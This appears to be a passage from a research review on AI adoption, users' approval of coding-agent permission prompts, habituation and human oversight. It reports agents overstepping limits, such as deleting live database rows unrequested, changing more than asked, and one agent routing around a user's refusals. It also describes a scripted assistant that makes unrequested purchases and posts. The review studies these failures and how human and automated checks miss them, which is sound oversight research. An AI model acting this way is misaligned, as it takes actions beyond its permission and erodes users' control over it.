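Many chatbot users share the worry, however. In the same survey, 71% of adults expected increased use of AI to make their personal information less secure, and 49% used chatbots. At least 20% of adults, or two in five chatbot users, must therefore have expected this and used one anyway. Non-users may also name privacy because it sounds like a better reason than not having got round to trying a chatbot.

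Pew did not ask whether people avoid AI because they worry about losing control to it, so the survey does not measure how many do.

### Concern and frequent use in Britain

In *Women Worry, Men Adopt?*, Stephany and Duszynski (2026) examined whether concern about AI's effects on society helps predict who uses it often. They used a British government survey of 9,172 people, each interviewed in 2023 or 2024. They defined frequent users as people who used generative AI for personal purposes at least once a week (20.9% of men and 15.5% of women). They also gave each person a risk score based on how many of four things the person thought AI endangered: mental health, the climate, data privacy and jobs.

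They then used random forests, a machine-learning method that combines many decision trees. Each tree sorts people by characteristics, such as whether they have a degree and whether their risk score is above a certain level, to predict who is a frequent user. Stephany and Duszynski used the 2024 data to build separate forests for men and women in three age groups, and measured how much each characteristic contributed to the predictions.

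| Age | Rank of the risk score among predictors for women | Rank for men |
|---|---|---|
| 18–35 | 2nd | 5th |
| 36–50 | 1st | 1st |
| 51 and over | 1st | 2nd |

Perceived risk was thus one of the best predictors of women's use, and it contributed more to the predictions for women than for men in every age group. But the predictors were weak as a group, so perceived risk may still be a weak predictor. Given one frequent user and one other person, the forests would pick out the frequent user between 61% and 70% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing.

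The rankings also don't show whether worried people use AI more or less, since either pattern would help a random forest make predictions. To find out, we have to look at how many people with each concern were frequent users in 2024.

| Risk that people saw in AI | Frequent users among women | Among men | Among everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| All respondents, whatever their views | 14.7% | 20.4% | 17.5% |
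| Job losses | 11.9% | 18.7% | 15.0% |
| Data privacy | 11.8% | 21.0% | 16.4% |
| Mental health | 13.9% | 33.4% | 22.2% |
| Climate | 18.7% | 27.8% | 23.1% |
| Loss of human agency | 10.6% | 15.9% | 13.2% |

Women who worried about privacy or jobs used AI somewhat less than women overall. Women who worried about mental health used it about as much, and those who worried about the climate used it more, though there were only about 200 of them and the difference could be chance. The gap in use between men and women was wider among people who worried about mental health, nearly all because the men used AI more. A third of these men were frequent users, compared with a fifth of men overall. Stephany and Duszynski nevertheless treat the wider gap as a sign that such concerns hold women back. Perhaps men who use AI a lot see more of what it can do to people. Age could also explain the men's higher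 use, if younger men are more likely to name this risk.

The survey had different respondents each year, so the researchers couldn't see whether people who became less worried then used AI more. Instead, they matched 2023 respondents with 2024 respondents of the same age, sex, education and occupation. Among women aged 18 to 35, the 2024 woman used AI more than her 2023 match in 34% of the pairs where she was also more optimistic about its effect on society, but in 14% of the other pairs. For young men the figures were 38% and 22%, a difference that was not statistically significant.

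Each pair consists of two different people, so the comparison doesn't show how any one person changed. If optimists use AI more for any reason, including that using it made them optimistic, the more optimistic member of a pair will tend to be the heavier user. The matching therefore adds little to a single year's data, in which 31% of optimists were frequent users, compared with 17.5% of everyone. Stephany and Duszynski say that the comparison doesn't identify cause and effect.

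### Concern about losing control

The British respondents who saw a risk of losing human agency come closest to the people this question is about. About 13% of them were frequent personal users of AI, while the published figures imply about 19% for the other respondents. The difference appears among both men and women and is too large to be due to chance. It also appears at work, where 11% of those who named the risk used AI every week, compared with about 15% of the rest.

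These figures aren't adjusted for age, though. Only 5% of people aged 75 and over were frequent users, compared with 31% of those aged 25 to 34. If older people were more likely to name loss of agency as a risk, age could explain the difference without the concern affecting anyone's behaviour.

A study of employees found weak evidence of the opposite. *Work Design and Multidimensional AI Threat as Predictors of Workplace AI Adoption* (Reich, Wolfe and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey that asked 2,257 people at one organisation whether AI was reducing their control over how they did their work. Those who felt a greater loss of control were slightly more likely to use AI, after the researchers allowed for the nature of their jobs and other worries about AI. This result only just reached statistical significance, and the researchers tested eight predictors at once, so it may be due to chance.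 Loss of control had no clear link with how often people used AI or how long they had been using it.

One explanation is that employees can't easily act on the concern because their employer expects them to use AI. Another is that using AI makes people feel they have lost control. The first is less convincing because employees with more autonomy were more likely to use AI in this study. The two surveys also asked about different things, and a person may fear that humanity will lose its agency while still feeling in control of her own work.

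### What people would hand over to an agent

People who use AI can still exercise control by limiting what they delegate. In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026) asked 289 American adults with experience of AI how much of various tasks they would want an agent to do. The 45 scenarios covered nine areas of life, from booking travel to supporting someone in emotional distress. Each person rated one scenario from each area from 0 (none of the task) to 4 (all of it). Average ratings ranged from 1.51 for mental health and emotional support to 2.40 for travel.

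Wheeler and colleagues then estimated how each attitude related to the amount of automation people wanted, holding the others constant. They measured the attitudes below on five-point scales and earlier use with a yes-or-no question.

| Attitude or experience | Change in automation wanted, per point |
|---|---|
| Trust in the agent to do the task | +0.47 |
| Wanting AI to take the lead in a human-AI team | +0.20 |
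| Having already used AI for the task | +0.16 |
| Expecting to save money | +0.07 |
| Fear that life would become less fulfilling | −0.08 |
| Concern about privacy | 0.00 |

People at opposite ends of the trust scale would differ by nearly two points in how much they wanted to automate, while people at opposite ends of the fulfilment scale would differ by only about 0.3. People's general attitude to AI had no clear link with their answers once the researchers accounted for how far they trusted the agent with the task. This fits psychologists' principle of compatibility, because the question about trust concerned the task itself and the question about AI in general did not.

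The zero for privacy shows only that privacy concern adds nothing to a prediction that already includes trust and the other attitudes. People may still consider privacy when they delegate. For example, a woman who worries about her bank details may not trust an agent with her finances, and so want to handle them herself. Her worry has changed what she would delegate, but a model that holds trust constant attributes the whole effect to trust. The link with earlier use is also ambiguous. People may have got used to handing over the task, learned that AI does it well, or tried AI early because they never liked doing the task themselves.

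When people described in their own words how they wanted the agent to work, many asked for what Wheeler and colleagues call bounded autonomy, in which the agent does much of the task while the person stays involved or makes the final decision. One participant wanted it to act "autonomously, but I want to approve and review major changes". In about 48% of the answers, people asked the agent to carry out the task itself. In 66% they asked for help or collaboration, and in 26% they asked for both.

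In only 9% of the answers, participants explicitly reserved the right to review, approve or override what the agent did. Many others may have wanted oversight but not thought to say so, because the question didn't mention it. Still, the low figure suggests that supervision is not the first thing people think of when they imagine an agent doing their chores, at least among experienced users. More than half of the participants used AI language models every day, and 62% had a positive attitude to AI.

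The study also measured preferences rather than behaviour. No agent booked anything, and no participant had to stop what they were doing to approve a major change. A present-biased person could sincerely ask for that approval step and then approve changes without checking them when prompted.

### How concerns change after people start using AI

To find out whether using AI changes people's concerns about it, researchers have to question the same people before and after they start. Shoghli, Banani Ardecani and Mohamadi Hezaveh (2026), in *Persona Migration and Expectation Recalibration in Generative AI Adoption*, did this at North Carolina's Department of Transportation, which gave about 175 employees Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant built into office software, for eight weeks in 2025. Most had little or no experience with it. The study analysed 124 employees who answered both surveys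 and reported concerns separately for those whose opinion of Copilot had worsened and for everyone else. Combining the two groups gives these approximate totals.

| Concern about Copilot | Before the pilot | After eight weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 74% | 44% |
| Privacy and data | 56% | 23% |
| Jobs and skills | 18% | 44% |
| No concerns | 18% | 39% |

Concern about jobs and skills, including becoming too reliant on AI, more than doubled. We would not expect this increase if repetition simply dulled people's worries about AI. The employees seem to have replaced some worries with others as they learned what the tool did.

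Employees' trust in Copilot barely changed, from 3.20 to 3.24 on a five-point scale, and they found the tool less useful than they had expected. The rules of the pilot may explain their reduced concern better than trust does. Employees had to keep confidential data out of Copilot and check its output before using it, and they received training throughout. Someone who follows those rules has less reason to worry about privacy or accuracy, just as some participants in Colnago and colleagues' study worried less because they had already protected themselves. The pilot had no comparison group without Copilot, so the researchers couldn't separate the effects of use, training and the passage of time.

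Employees may also have worried less about accuracy because they gave Copilot fewer tasks that required accuracy. Before the pilot, about 73% expected to use it for data and charts, but only 43% reported doing so, and some complained about how it worked in Excel. Employees may have been exercising control by trying the tool, finding where it was weak and no longer delegating that kind of work. Or the feature may have been too poor to be worth using. Either way, a manager who looked only at the decline in concern would miss that people had narrowed what they delegated.

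### Which concerns predict which behaviour

The evidence is strongest that people with a generally gloomy view of AI use it less, although using it may also make them less gloomy. Worry about personal information partly explains why some people avoid chatbots, but it does little to predict what experienced users would delegate once their trust in the agent is taken into account. Distrust of an agent with a particular task is the best predictor of wanting to keep that task. Concern about the climate or mental health doesn't seem to reduce use. The evidence is mixed on whether people who are concerned about losing control use AI less. Worried members of the British public do, but studies of employees don't show this pattern.

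All these studies relied on what people said they did or would do. To settle the matter, researchers would need a panel that links concern about losing control to logged use. They would ask the same people every month how concerned they were about AI acting without their approval and, with their permission, record how often they used AI and which tasks they gave it. If U is a person's use in one month and C is her concern the month before, then

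U = a + b × C + chance variation,

where a stands for everything about her that stays the same, such as her temperament. Comparing each person with herself over time removes a. A negative b would mean that people use AI less after becoming more concerned. The researchers would also have to test the reverse, whether people become less concerned after a month of heavy use, and analyse use that an employer requires separately from use that people choose.

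The panel would have to be fairly large. Effects in privacy research are small, so the correlation between changes in concern and changes in use could plausibly be only −0.1. To have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of that size, a simple comparison of two surveys would need nearly 800 people.

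## Whether users approve more because they stop looking or because trust is earned

The tasks people give an agent don't show how closely they supervise it. Users of programming agents approve nearly every request, and many let the agent act without asking. This is a warning sign if they have stopped checking what the agent does, but good news if they have learned that checking is rarely worth the time.

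### What a 97% approval rate can show

A high approval rate is consistent with earned trust. If 97% of an agent's requests are harmless, a perfect reviewer who checks them all will approve 97%. Claude Code users approve 97% of requests, and Anthropic accepts that most are probably for safe, routine commands. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined nearly a million actions by agents running on the company's models, and only 0.8% of them appeared to be irreversible.

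Let p be the share of requests that a user ought to refuse, a the share of acceptable requests that she approves, and m the share of bad requests that she approves. Her approval rate is then

(1 − p) × a + p × m.

If 1 in 1,000 requests is bad, catching every bad request lowers a user's approval rate by only a tenth of a percentage point compared with catching none. The approval rate is therefore almost useless for estimating the share of bad requests a user approves, which is what matters for safety. The refusal rate is no more useful. A user who refuses 3% of requests refuses 30 in every 1,000, at least 29 of which would be harmless.

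Users can check less and still check well. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) describes how people can misjudge AI-written code by approving plausible work without enough scrutiny or by rejecting useful work despite good evidence for it. Someone who avoids both mistakes will check less as an agent's record improves. But they should still look harder at a request to delete files than at a request to read one, and harder at an agent that keeps making mistakes. Researchers can test whether users adjust their checking in these ways.

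The 97% figure leaves out many of the users who check least. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let it run some shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system) without asking. According to Anthropic, 5% allowed any shell command, and another 43% allowed any program in a language such as Python, which in practice permits almost as much. The share of users with such a rule was growing by about 5 percentage points every five weeks. At some point, 62% of users had turned prompts off or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with prompts off.

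Habituation doesn't explain these rules well, because someone who no longer notices prompts has little reason to get rid of them. Users who write such rules may trust the agent or may just be tired of interruptions. Still, a rule that allows every Python program is hard to call calibrated, since it treats a harmless test the same as a script that wipes a database.

As such rules spread, the remaining prompts should be less routine on average, and we might expect users to refuse more of them. But Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, published earlier in 2026, reported a 93% approval rate, so the rate seems to have risen. The agent may be making better requests, the mix of users may have changed, or users may have become less careful.

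Users reject 39% of plans, in which Claude Code sets out what it intends to do before it starts, a much higher rate than for prompts. This counts against the idea that they are resigned to whatever the agent proposes, but it doesn't prove that they read plans more carefully than prompts. Plans may deserve rejection more often, because an agent is more likely to misunderstand what a programmer wants than to get a simple command wrong, such as one that lists files.

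The reasons developers give for stepping in support this second reading. For *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use programming agents. The most common reasons for stepping in were that the agent had misunderstood the task (65%), chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach (54%) or changed more than the developer had requested (51%). Only 34% said they had stepped in because the agent was about to run a risky or destructive command. Developers seem to supervise the direction of the work more than its safety, and the natural time to correct the direction is when they review a plan.

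### How supervision changes with experience

Anthropic's usage study provides the best evidence that users who approve more are still paying attention. People with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions approved every action automatically in about 20% of their sessions, while people who had reached 750 sessions did so in over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. A turn is one stretch of work between the agent starting and stopping.

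Anthropic concludes that people begin by approving each step and later let the agent run, watching it and stepping in when something goes wrong. If so, approval logs leave out much of the control that experienced users exercise. Habituation alone would not explain why these users interrupt more, since people who had merely stopped paying attention would have no reason to do so.

However, the interruptions seem to have little to do with preventing harm. In a sample of 500,000, users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), or because the agent was slow, stuck or excessive (17%). Others had got enough help, wanted to do the next step themselves or had changed their minds about what they wanted. Anthropic does not list stopping a dangerous action among the common reasons.

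The extra interruptions may not make up for the refusals that users give up. Suppose a turn contains five permission prompts and a user refuses each with a probability of 3%. She will refuse at least one in about 14% of turns. If she switches to automatic approval, she loses those refusals, and interrupting in another 4% of turns does not replace them. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* takes the more sceptical view that experienced users give the agent more freedom without intervening much more often.

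The published averages also don't show whether the users who approve actions automatically are the same ones who interrupt often. Some experienced users might approve everything automatically and never look, while others approve by hand and interrupt often. To support its reading, Anthropic would need to show that interruptions are common in sessions with automatic approval.

The comparison may also partly reflect who keeps using the product. It covers people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and the study came out five months later, so anyone with 750 sessions had averaged about five a day. People who distrusted the agent had probably left by then. Anthropic notes that experienced users may attempt harder tasks, which need more human input. It also notes that Claude Code at the time required manual approval by default, so some of the increase in automatic approval may come from people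 who wanted it from the start but took a while to change the setting.

Figures from the company's own staff are closer to what a test of calibrated trust requires, because they include a measure of how well the agent performed. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on employees' hardest tasks doubled, and the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. People intervened less as the agent got better, as they should if their trust is calibrated. (Claude itself judged which sessions had succeeded.)

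Supervision of agents on the company's public platform fits calibrated trust less well. A person appeared to be involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on complex ones, even though complex tasks give an agent more room to go wrong. Anthropic suggests that approving every step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows, which is a matter of people's limited time rather than whether the agent deserves more trust on harder work.

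### Reviewers who approve more AI-written code

Programmers also check agents' work after it is done. When an agent has finished a change to a shared project, it can ask the maintainers to accept the change by submitting a pull request. A reviewer reads the code, then approves it, asks for changes or leaves comments. Public projects keep records of these reviews, so researchers can follow individual reviewers over time.

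Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, analyzed 11,429 reviews from about seven months of 2025 by 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten pull requests from AI agents. They divided the reviews into ten groups by how early or late each came in its reviewer's sequence. The approval rate rose from 27.9% in the earliest group to 42.4% in the latest, while the number of comments on specific lines of code fell 22%, from 1.01 to 0.79 per review.

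The 14.5-point gap is between the two ends of an uneven series, so it overstates the typical change. The researchers split each reviewer's record into an early and a late part, and approval rose from 30.1% in the early part to 36.8% in the late part. Of the reviewers, 52% became more approving, 28% became less approving and the rest did not change.

Reviewers might have approved more because the agents improved during 2025. If so, approval should depend more on the date than on how many reviews a person had done. Yu and colleagues estimated both effects separately for each of 343 reviewers and found that experience predicted approval, while the date added almost nothing. But a reviewer's experience and the date always increase together, and most of these reviewers had done a few dozen reviews at most, so the two effects are hard to separate.

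The researchers also checked whether agents had begun submitting easier work. The median pull request stayed about the same size, although a 50-line change can be trivial or very difficult. Among people who had reviewed work by more than one agent, approval rose by similar amounts for three agents (8.7 to 9.8 points), which makes it less likely that one improving product caused the increase. Approval fell for a fourth agent, but that estimate is based on only ten reviewers. All four agents received updates that year, so they may have improved together.

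The most informative check, a comparison with pull requests that people had written for the same projects, showed that reviewers had not become more lenient in general. In January 2025, reviewers approved 30.7% of agents' pull requests and 37.8% of people's. The rate for agents rose to 41.7% by July, while the rate for people fell to 29.1% in June and lower still in July, when there were few reviews.

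Yu and colleagues take this as a sign that reviewers adapted specifically to agents, but it fits poorly with their view that habituation is the most likely cause. Because habituation generalises, some of the carelessness should have carried over to people's pull requests, which appear on the same website in much the same layout. A growing belief that agents' code was good would not carry over.

Their main evidence for habituation is that comments fell most among the reviewers whose approval rose most. They argue that reviewers whose trust was rational would have kept inspecting the code just as closely. But reviewers often comment to point out problems, so they would also comment less if the code had fewer problems. It is also reasonable to inspect an agent's work less when there is good reason to trust it. The median delay before a review rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, probably because pull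 requests waited longer in a queue, since reading one takes far less time than that.

To tell whether reviewers approved more because trust was earned or because they stopped looking, we would need to know how good the code was, which Yu and colleagues could not measure. Suppose the share of pull requests that deserved approval rose from 28% to 42% and reviewers judged every one correctly. Their approval rate would rise by 14 points. It would rise by about as much if that share stayed at 28% and reviewers also began approving a fifth of the bad ones, but then about a third of everything they approved would be bad.

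*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at a software company that had set out to double its output of pull requests with AI. The share of pull requests that received a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. Yet the company did not have to undo a larger share of its changes, and developers were no more likely to submit a bug fix than a new feature in the weeks after an AI-written change. These measures show no sudden drop in quality as human review declined, which is what we would expect if the trust was earned. But automated review spread from about 19% to 84% of pull requests over the same period and may have caught what people missed. He and colleagues also warn that their measures can overlook defects, outages and code that becomes hard to maintain.

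The company's records suggest that lack of time was a bigger problem than habituation. The number of pull requests per reviewer doubled. A typical reviewer still commented on about three a month but approved roughly twice as many without comment. If repetition had dulled reviewers' attention, they should have commented on fewer pull requests. The steady number is what we would expect if reviewers had a fixed amount of time for careful review and approved the rest without looking closely.

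Reviewers at this company did not treat AI-written code more leniently either. Pull requests labelled as AI-written received about 9% more human comments than other pull requests of similar size by the same author in the same month. In Rahman and colleagues' survey of 239 practitioners, 64.9% said they initially trusted AI-written pull requests less than human ones, and 61.1% said they required more evidence before approving them. If doubts remained, 43.9% would block an AI-written change, while 19.4% would block a human one.

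These answers describe people who adjust their standards to the source of the code, but they don't show whether those people can tell good code from bad. Rahman and colleagues cite an experiment by Singh and colleagues in which 385 developers decided whether to accept code changes. Developers accepted more of the incorrect changes when the code was complex. Calibrated reviewers should have been more cautious with code they found hard to follow.

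### A dangerous command among harmless ones

In August 2026 Anthropic published a test of whether people notice a request that nobody should approve. The company hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor and had them work with Claude Code in an environment built for the study. The testers knew they were in an evaluation but not what it was about. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. They changed only the text, so approving it did no damage. They also ran the same commands through the automated check from Claude Code's automatic mode.

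| | Automated check blocked it | Automated check allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 | 143 (13.6%) |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 (86.4%) |
| Total | 937 (89%) | 116 (11%) | 1,053 |

The testers did not make up for the weaknesses of the automated check. They refused about 15% of the commands that it blocked, but only 5% of those that it allowed.

Testers also caught fewer of the dangerous commands as sessions went on, about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This decline looks like habituation, but it accounts for only about 4% of the misses. If all 1,053 testers had done as well as those who saw the command early, about 874 would still have approved it, compared with the 910 who did.

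Most testers therefore missed the command too early in the session for a long series of prompts to be the main cause. Some habituation could still have happened quickly, since people's response to a repeated warning can weaken after only one or two viewings, and Anthropic does not say how many prompts count as "early". Testers may also have brought habits from other work. A chart caption that Willison reproduces describes them as paid developers, and many developers have clicked through thousands of such requests.

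Earned trust doesn't explain the early misses any better. An agent that has made only a few requests has no track record, although testers could have relied on good experiences with similar agents. Even 50 harmless prompts are too little evidence to justify much more trust.

Bounded rationality fits better, because it predicts misses from the first prompt. The test also gave participants good reason to skip checks, since they presumably wanted to finish and would have lost none of their own code if a folder were deleted. A programmer with a year of her own work on the machine might do much better than 13.6%. However, the participants knew they were being watched, which usually makes people more careful.

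The decline from 17% to 5% is also hard to interpret. Anthropic does not say that it randomized either the timing of the dangerous command or the length of sessions. Someone who instantly approves everything gets through more prompts in an hour than someone who reads them, so the group with 50 or more prompts may have contained more careless people from the start. Tiredness could also have lowered the catch rate. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to randomly assign each tester to see the command at, say, the 5th or the 60th prompt, and count everyone assigned to the later position, including those who quit before reaching it.

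The company also had an interest in the result. It published the figures when it announced that automatic review would become Claude Code's default, and poor human performance made that change look better. Willison, who has no such interest, finds it believable that people asked to click "OK" every few steps will not behave safely.

Anthropic also examined sessions of real work from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, using an AI model to grade any harm. Of the flagged sessions in which users approved actions by hand, 6.3% contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, compared with 2.4% of those with automatic review. Users had something at stake in this work, and some still let through damaging actions that went beyond what they had asked for.

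Comparing the two figures is less reliable because users chose how to supervise. Anthropic advises people to review actions themselves when they change important live systems, so manual sessions may have involved more dangerous work. The company also acknowledges that switching to the automated check is "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully reviews every action. The check missed 17% of 52 real cases of overreach in an earlier test.

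Some harmful requests would get past even an attentive user. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of trouble with agents and traces 105 of them partly to failures of user review. In 80 of those, users had approved actions automatically, and in 31, the prompt did not tell them enough to decide. For instance, a request to run a script called "setup.py" looks routine, but approving it allows whatever the script contains. Anthropic's testers could have recognised the danger from the command itself, but programmers often won't be able to.

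### What programmers say about approving

Programmers themselves mention nearly every explanation for why users approve more. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115 others. Of the 107 who answered questions about permission requests, about a third (33.6%) said they had become less careful about them over time. One interviewee had worried about permissions at first but noticed that the requests were all similar: "So after that, I stopped caring." This closely fits the standard description of habituation, though the interviewee may also have concluded that similar requests carried similar risks.

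Other interviewees talked about time. One said that clicking every ten seconds defeats the purpose of working faster, and another often approved requests without much thought in the rush to deliver something. Trust also came up, with 31.8% of respondents saying they watched an agent less closely after it had performed reliably. One interviewee's experience was closer to resignation. After the interviewee refused several requests, the agent stopped asking and found another way to continue. A user who sees an agent work around her refusals may start to doubt that refusing has any effect.

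Nearly half of respondents (47.7%) said they read requests carefully, while 33.6% said they skimmed them and 20.6% said they approved by default. This is hard to reconcile with the planted-command test, in which only 13.6% of testers noticed a clearly dangerous command. Either people overestimate how carefully they read, or they read much more carefully when the work is their own.

Some evidence suggests that people check riskier requests more closely. In the same survey, 76.6% said they looked more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra system privileges, and 63.6% did so when a request was unexpected. Wu and colleagues found a similar but weaker pattern when they asked how often developers approved seven types of action without close review. The share who often did so was lowest for reading passwords and other sensitive files (21%) and highest for connecting to the internet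 or outside tools (36%). Overall, 64% often approved at least one type without close review, which can be reasonable for familiar, low-risk actions.

Comparisons between developers are less encouraging. Developers working on systems whose failure could cause physical, medical or operational harm reported approving six of the seven types of action without close review more often than other developers did, although they should have been the most careful. Developers who gave their agents more freedom did not compensate by reviewing requests more closely or adding safeguards. Those who reviewed code carefully were not reliably careful about approvals, either. Among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others.

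Wu and colleagues found that 70% of developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents often approved some actions without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The difference remained after the researchers controlled for how often and how long people had used agents. Learning about a problem is unlikely to make people careless. Perhaps people who delegate more hear about more problems, or people who approve carelessly run into problems themselves.

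*Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (2026) reports a similar pattern among 116 developers. Those who more often accepted AI-written code because it looked right had also encountered subtle bugs more often. If trust simply followed experience, developers who kept finding bugs should have become more suspicious. But accepting code because it looks right also lets more bugs through, and a single survey can't show which came first. Developers with more years in the profession read the code more carefully, so long experience does not always make people careless.

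Most developers in Wu and colleagues' survey were very or extremely concerned about agents having excessive permissions (64%) and running unsafe commands (62%). More concerned developers were somewhat more likely to take certain privacy precautions, such as removing sensitive details before giving an agent a task. But the researchers compared concerns with safeguard use in 80 combinations and found no clear relationship in any of them. Because the concerns and safeguards were both about agents, this mismatch is harder to dismiss than one between a general worry about AI and a particular click.

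Salerno and colleagues conclude that software that learns from users' past decisions might treat fifty approvals of similar commands as a sign that the user wants it to approve the next one for her. But she could just as easily have approved them because she was tired or facing a deadline, and the software would then treat hasty approvals as lasting permission.

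## Whether people take control when it is made easy

If people approve an agent's requests because they are resigned or short of time, we would expect them to use a control that is easy and effective, whereas we would expect indifferent people to ignore it. The clearest test so far comes from privacy, where Apple gave iPhone users an easy and fairly effective way to refuse tracking.

### Apple's tracking prompt

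Each iPhone has an advertising identifier, a code that lets companies recognise the same phone in different apps. Until April 2021, apps could read it unless the user found a setting that stopped them. Apple then began requiring apps to ask permission before tracking the user's activity in other companies' apps and websites. The user answers a prompt with one tap, on either "Allow" or "Ask App Not to Track", and developers may not remove features from people who refuse. When someone refuses, Apple withholds the identifier from the app, although some apps can still recognise the phone by piecing together other details about it.

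Kraft, Skiera and Koschella (2023), in *Economic Impact of Opt-in versus Opt-out Requirements for Personal Data Usage*, measured the effect using records of ad space offered for sale on phones in 19 countries. In the United States, the share of Apple traffic that advertisers could track fell from 73% to 18%. On Android phones, which had no such prompt, it stayed at about 94%, so a general change in attitudes to privacy can't explain the fall.

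The figures for the last day of the study, 31 March 2022, show where the trackable traffic went. Adults produced 93% of the traffic. Of that, 54% came from people who had not used a phone-wide setting to refuse all tracking requests. Apps had asked 93% of those people, and 36% of the people asked had agreed:

0.93 × 0.54 × 0.93 × 0.36 ≈ 0.17.

About 78% of adult traffic came from people who had either refused all tracking in advance or refused when asked. Before the prompt existed, only 21% had used the phone-wide setting. Use of that setting in early 2021 therefore greatly understated how many iPhone users objected to being tracked.

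These percentages count ad impressions, so someone who spends hours in free games counts for more than someone who rarely opens an app. Koschella also runs an advertising technology company, and that industry has an interest in showing that the prompt did damage. Other counts vary widely. IAPP's *Apple gets 4% US opt-in rate under ATT* reports an early figure from the analytics company Flurry, while CMOtech UK cites 2025 AppsFlyer figures of just under 51% for France and 47% for Germany. Some of the variation may come from companies using different denominators. In Kraft and colleagues' data, for example, the acceptance rate is 36% among people who were asked but 17% of all traffic.

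### How much the wording matters

An experiment avoids some of these problems. In *Ask App Not to Track*, DeGiulio, Lee and Birrell (2021) had 950 people install a news app that displayed a copy of Apple's prompt. Apple lets developers add a sentence explaining why they want to track, and the researchers varied that sentence. Half of the participants agreed when the stated purpose was to show them more relevant articles, but only 35.7% agreed when it was to show them advertisements outside the app. Whether the sentence described the benefits of agreeing or the drawbacks of refusing made almost no difference (42.3% and 42.2% agreed). Hinting that the app might start charging people if they refused also made almost no difference, but participants were about to delete the app and so had little reason to worry about being charged.

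The part that developers can't change seems to matter more. Apple also asks for permission to personalise advertisements in its own apps, but its prompt is friendlier, describing the benefits and not mentioning tracking. Baviskar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2024), in *ATT vs. Personalized Ads*, randomly showed one of the two styles to 11,000 iPhone users in the United States and Britain. Under the tracking prompt, 13% said they would accept, compared with 25% under the friendlier one. Two of the researchers work for Meta, which lost advertising revenue because of the tracking prompt, and participants only said what they would choose. The friendlier wording nearly doubled acceptance, but three quarters of people still said they would refuse, even when the request was presented as favourably as Apple presents its own.

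Some people refuse tracking because they misunderstand it. The tracking prompt made people 9 percentage points more likely to think that accepting would reveal their location. University of Bath's *Research shows mobile phone users do not understand* describes a study by Hutton and Ellis in which 43% of 312 people were confused or unclear about what tracking meant. The same belief about location led some people to accept tracking by a food delivery app, because they thought it couldn't find their house otherwise. Although most people used the control, Hutton and Ellis found no association between how much tracking people refused and how concerned they were about privacy in daily life.

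Germany should soon provide a better test of how much the wording matters. According to Reuters' *Apple to change app data consent rules, German regulator says*, the country's competition authority found in August 2026 that Apple's prompts favoured its own apps, and gave the company four months to make the prompt for other apps neutral. PPC Land's *Apple faces four month deadline to redesign ATT prompt in Germany* (2026) reports that Apple will remove the word "tracking" and a warning symbol of a raised hand. If most Germans still refuse while refusal rates elsewhere remain steady, it will be hard to attribute their choice to the word "tracking".

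Even if a prompt were perfectly neutral, people's responses would show only that they prefer privacy when they give up nothing for it. In the German DVD experiment, buyers had to give up a euro for privacy, and nearly all declined. Overseeing an AI agent usually means giving something up too, because users may refuse an action they need.

### Yan's experiment with standing rules

Letting people set rules in advance can make oversight easier. A user who tells her agent never to delete anything shouldn't have to refuse each deletion. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested whether people without software backgrounds would use such rules and whether the rules would protect them.

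The 113 participants supervised a simulated assistant through one scripted day, in which it sorted their inbox, got them to the airport and tidied their travel plans. Of its 18 actions, 11 were necessary for what the participant had asked, and the other seven went beyond the request (overreach). In those seven, the assistant tried to buy travel insurance, buy an airport lounge pass, call the airport, delete an old timesheet, post publicly about the trip, read the participant's bank transactions, and read their private messages.

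One group approved or refused every action. Another decided on only ten, including all those that overreached, because an AI model had reviewed the actions in advance and let the other eight run automatically. The last group began by writing four rules, one each for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and accessing private information. Each rule could allow the action, forbid it or require the assistant to ask. Actions outside the four categories ran automatically.

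| | Asked every time | Model reviewed first | Standing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Overreach approved when the assistant asked | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |
| Time spent, including writing rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

Yan found that people who wrote rules blocked less overreach than people who decided every time. The difference was 20.1 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1) after adjusting for differences between actions and the order in which they appeared. The 14.5-point gap between the rules group and the model-review group was no longer statistically reliable after a correction for multiple comparisons.

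Participants' rules let little overreach through without a prompt. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10. The assistant attempted 245 acts of overreach, of which the "never" rules blocked 31 and the "allow" rules let 15 run. The other 199 triggered prompts, and participants approved 133 of these, which made up most of the 148 acts of overreach that the assistant carried out.

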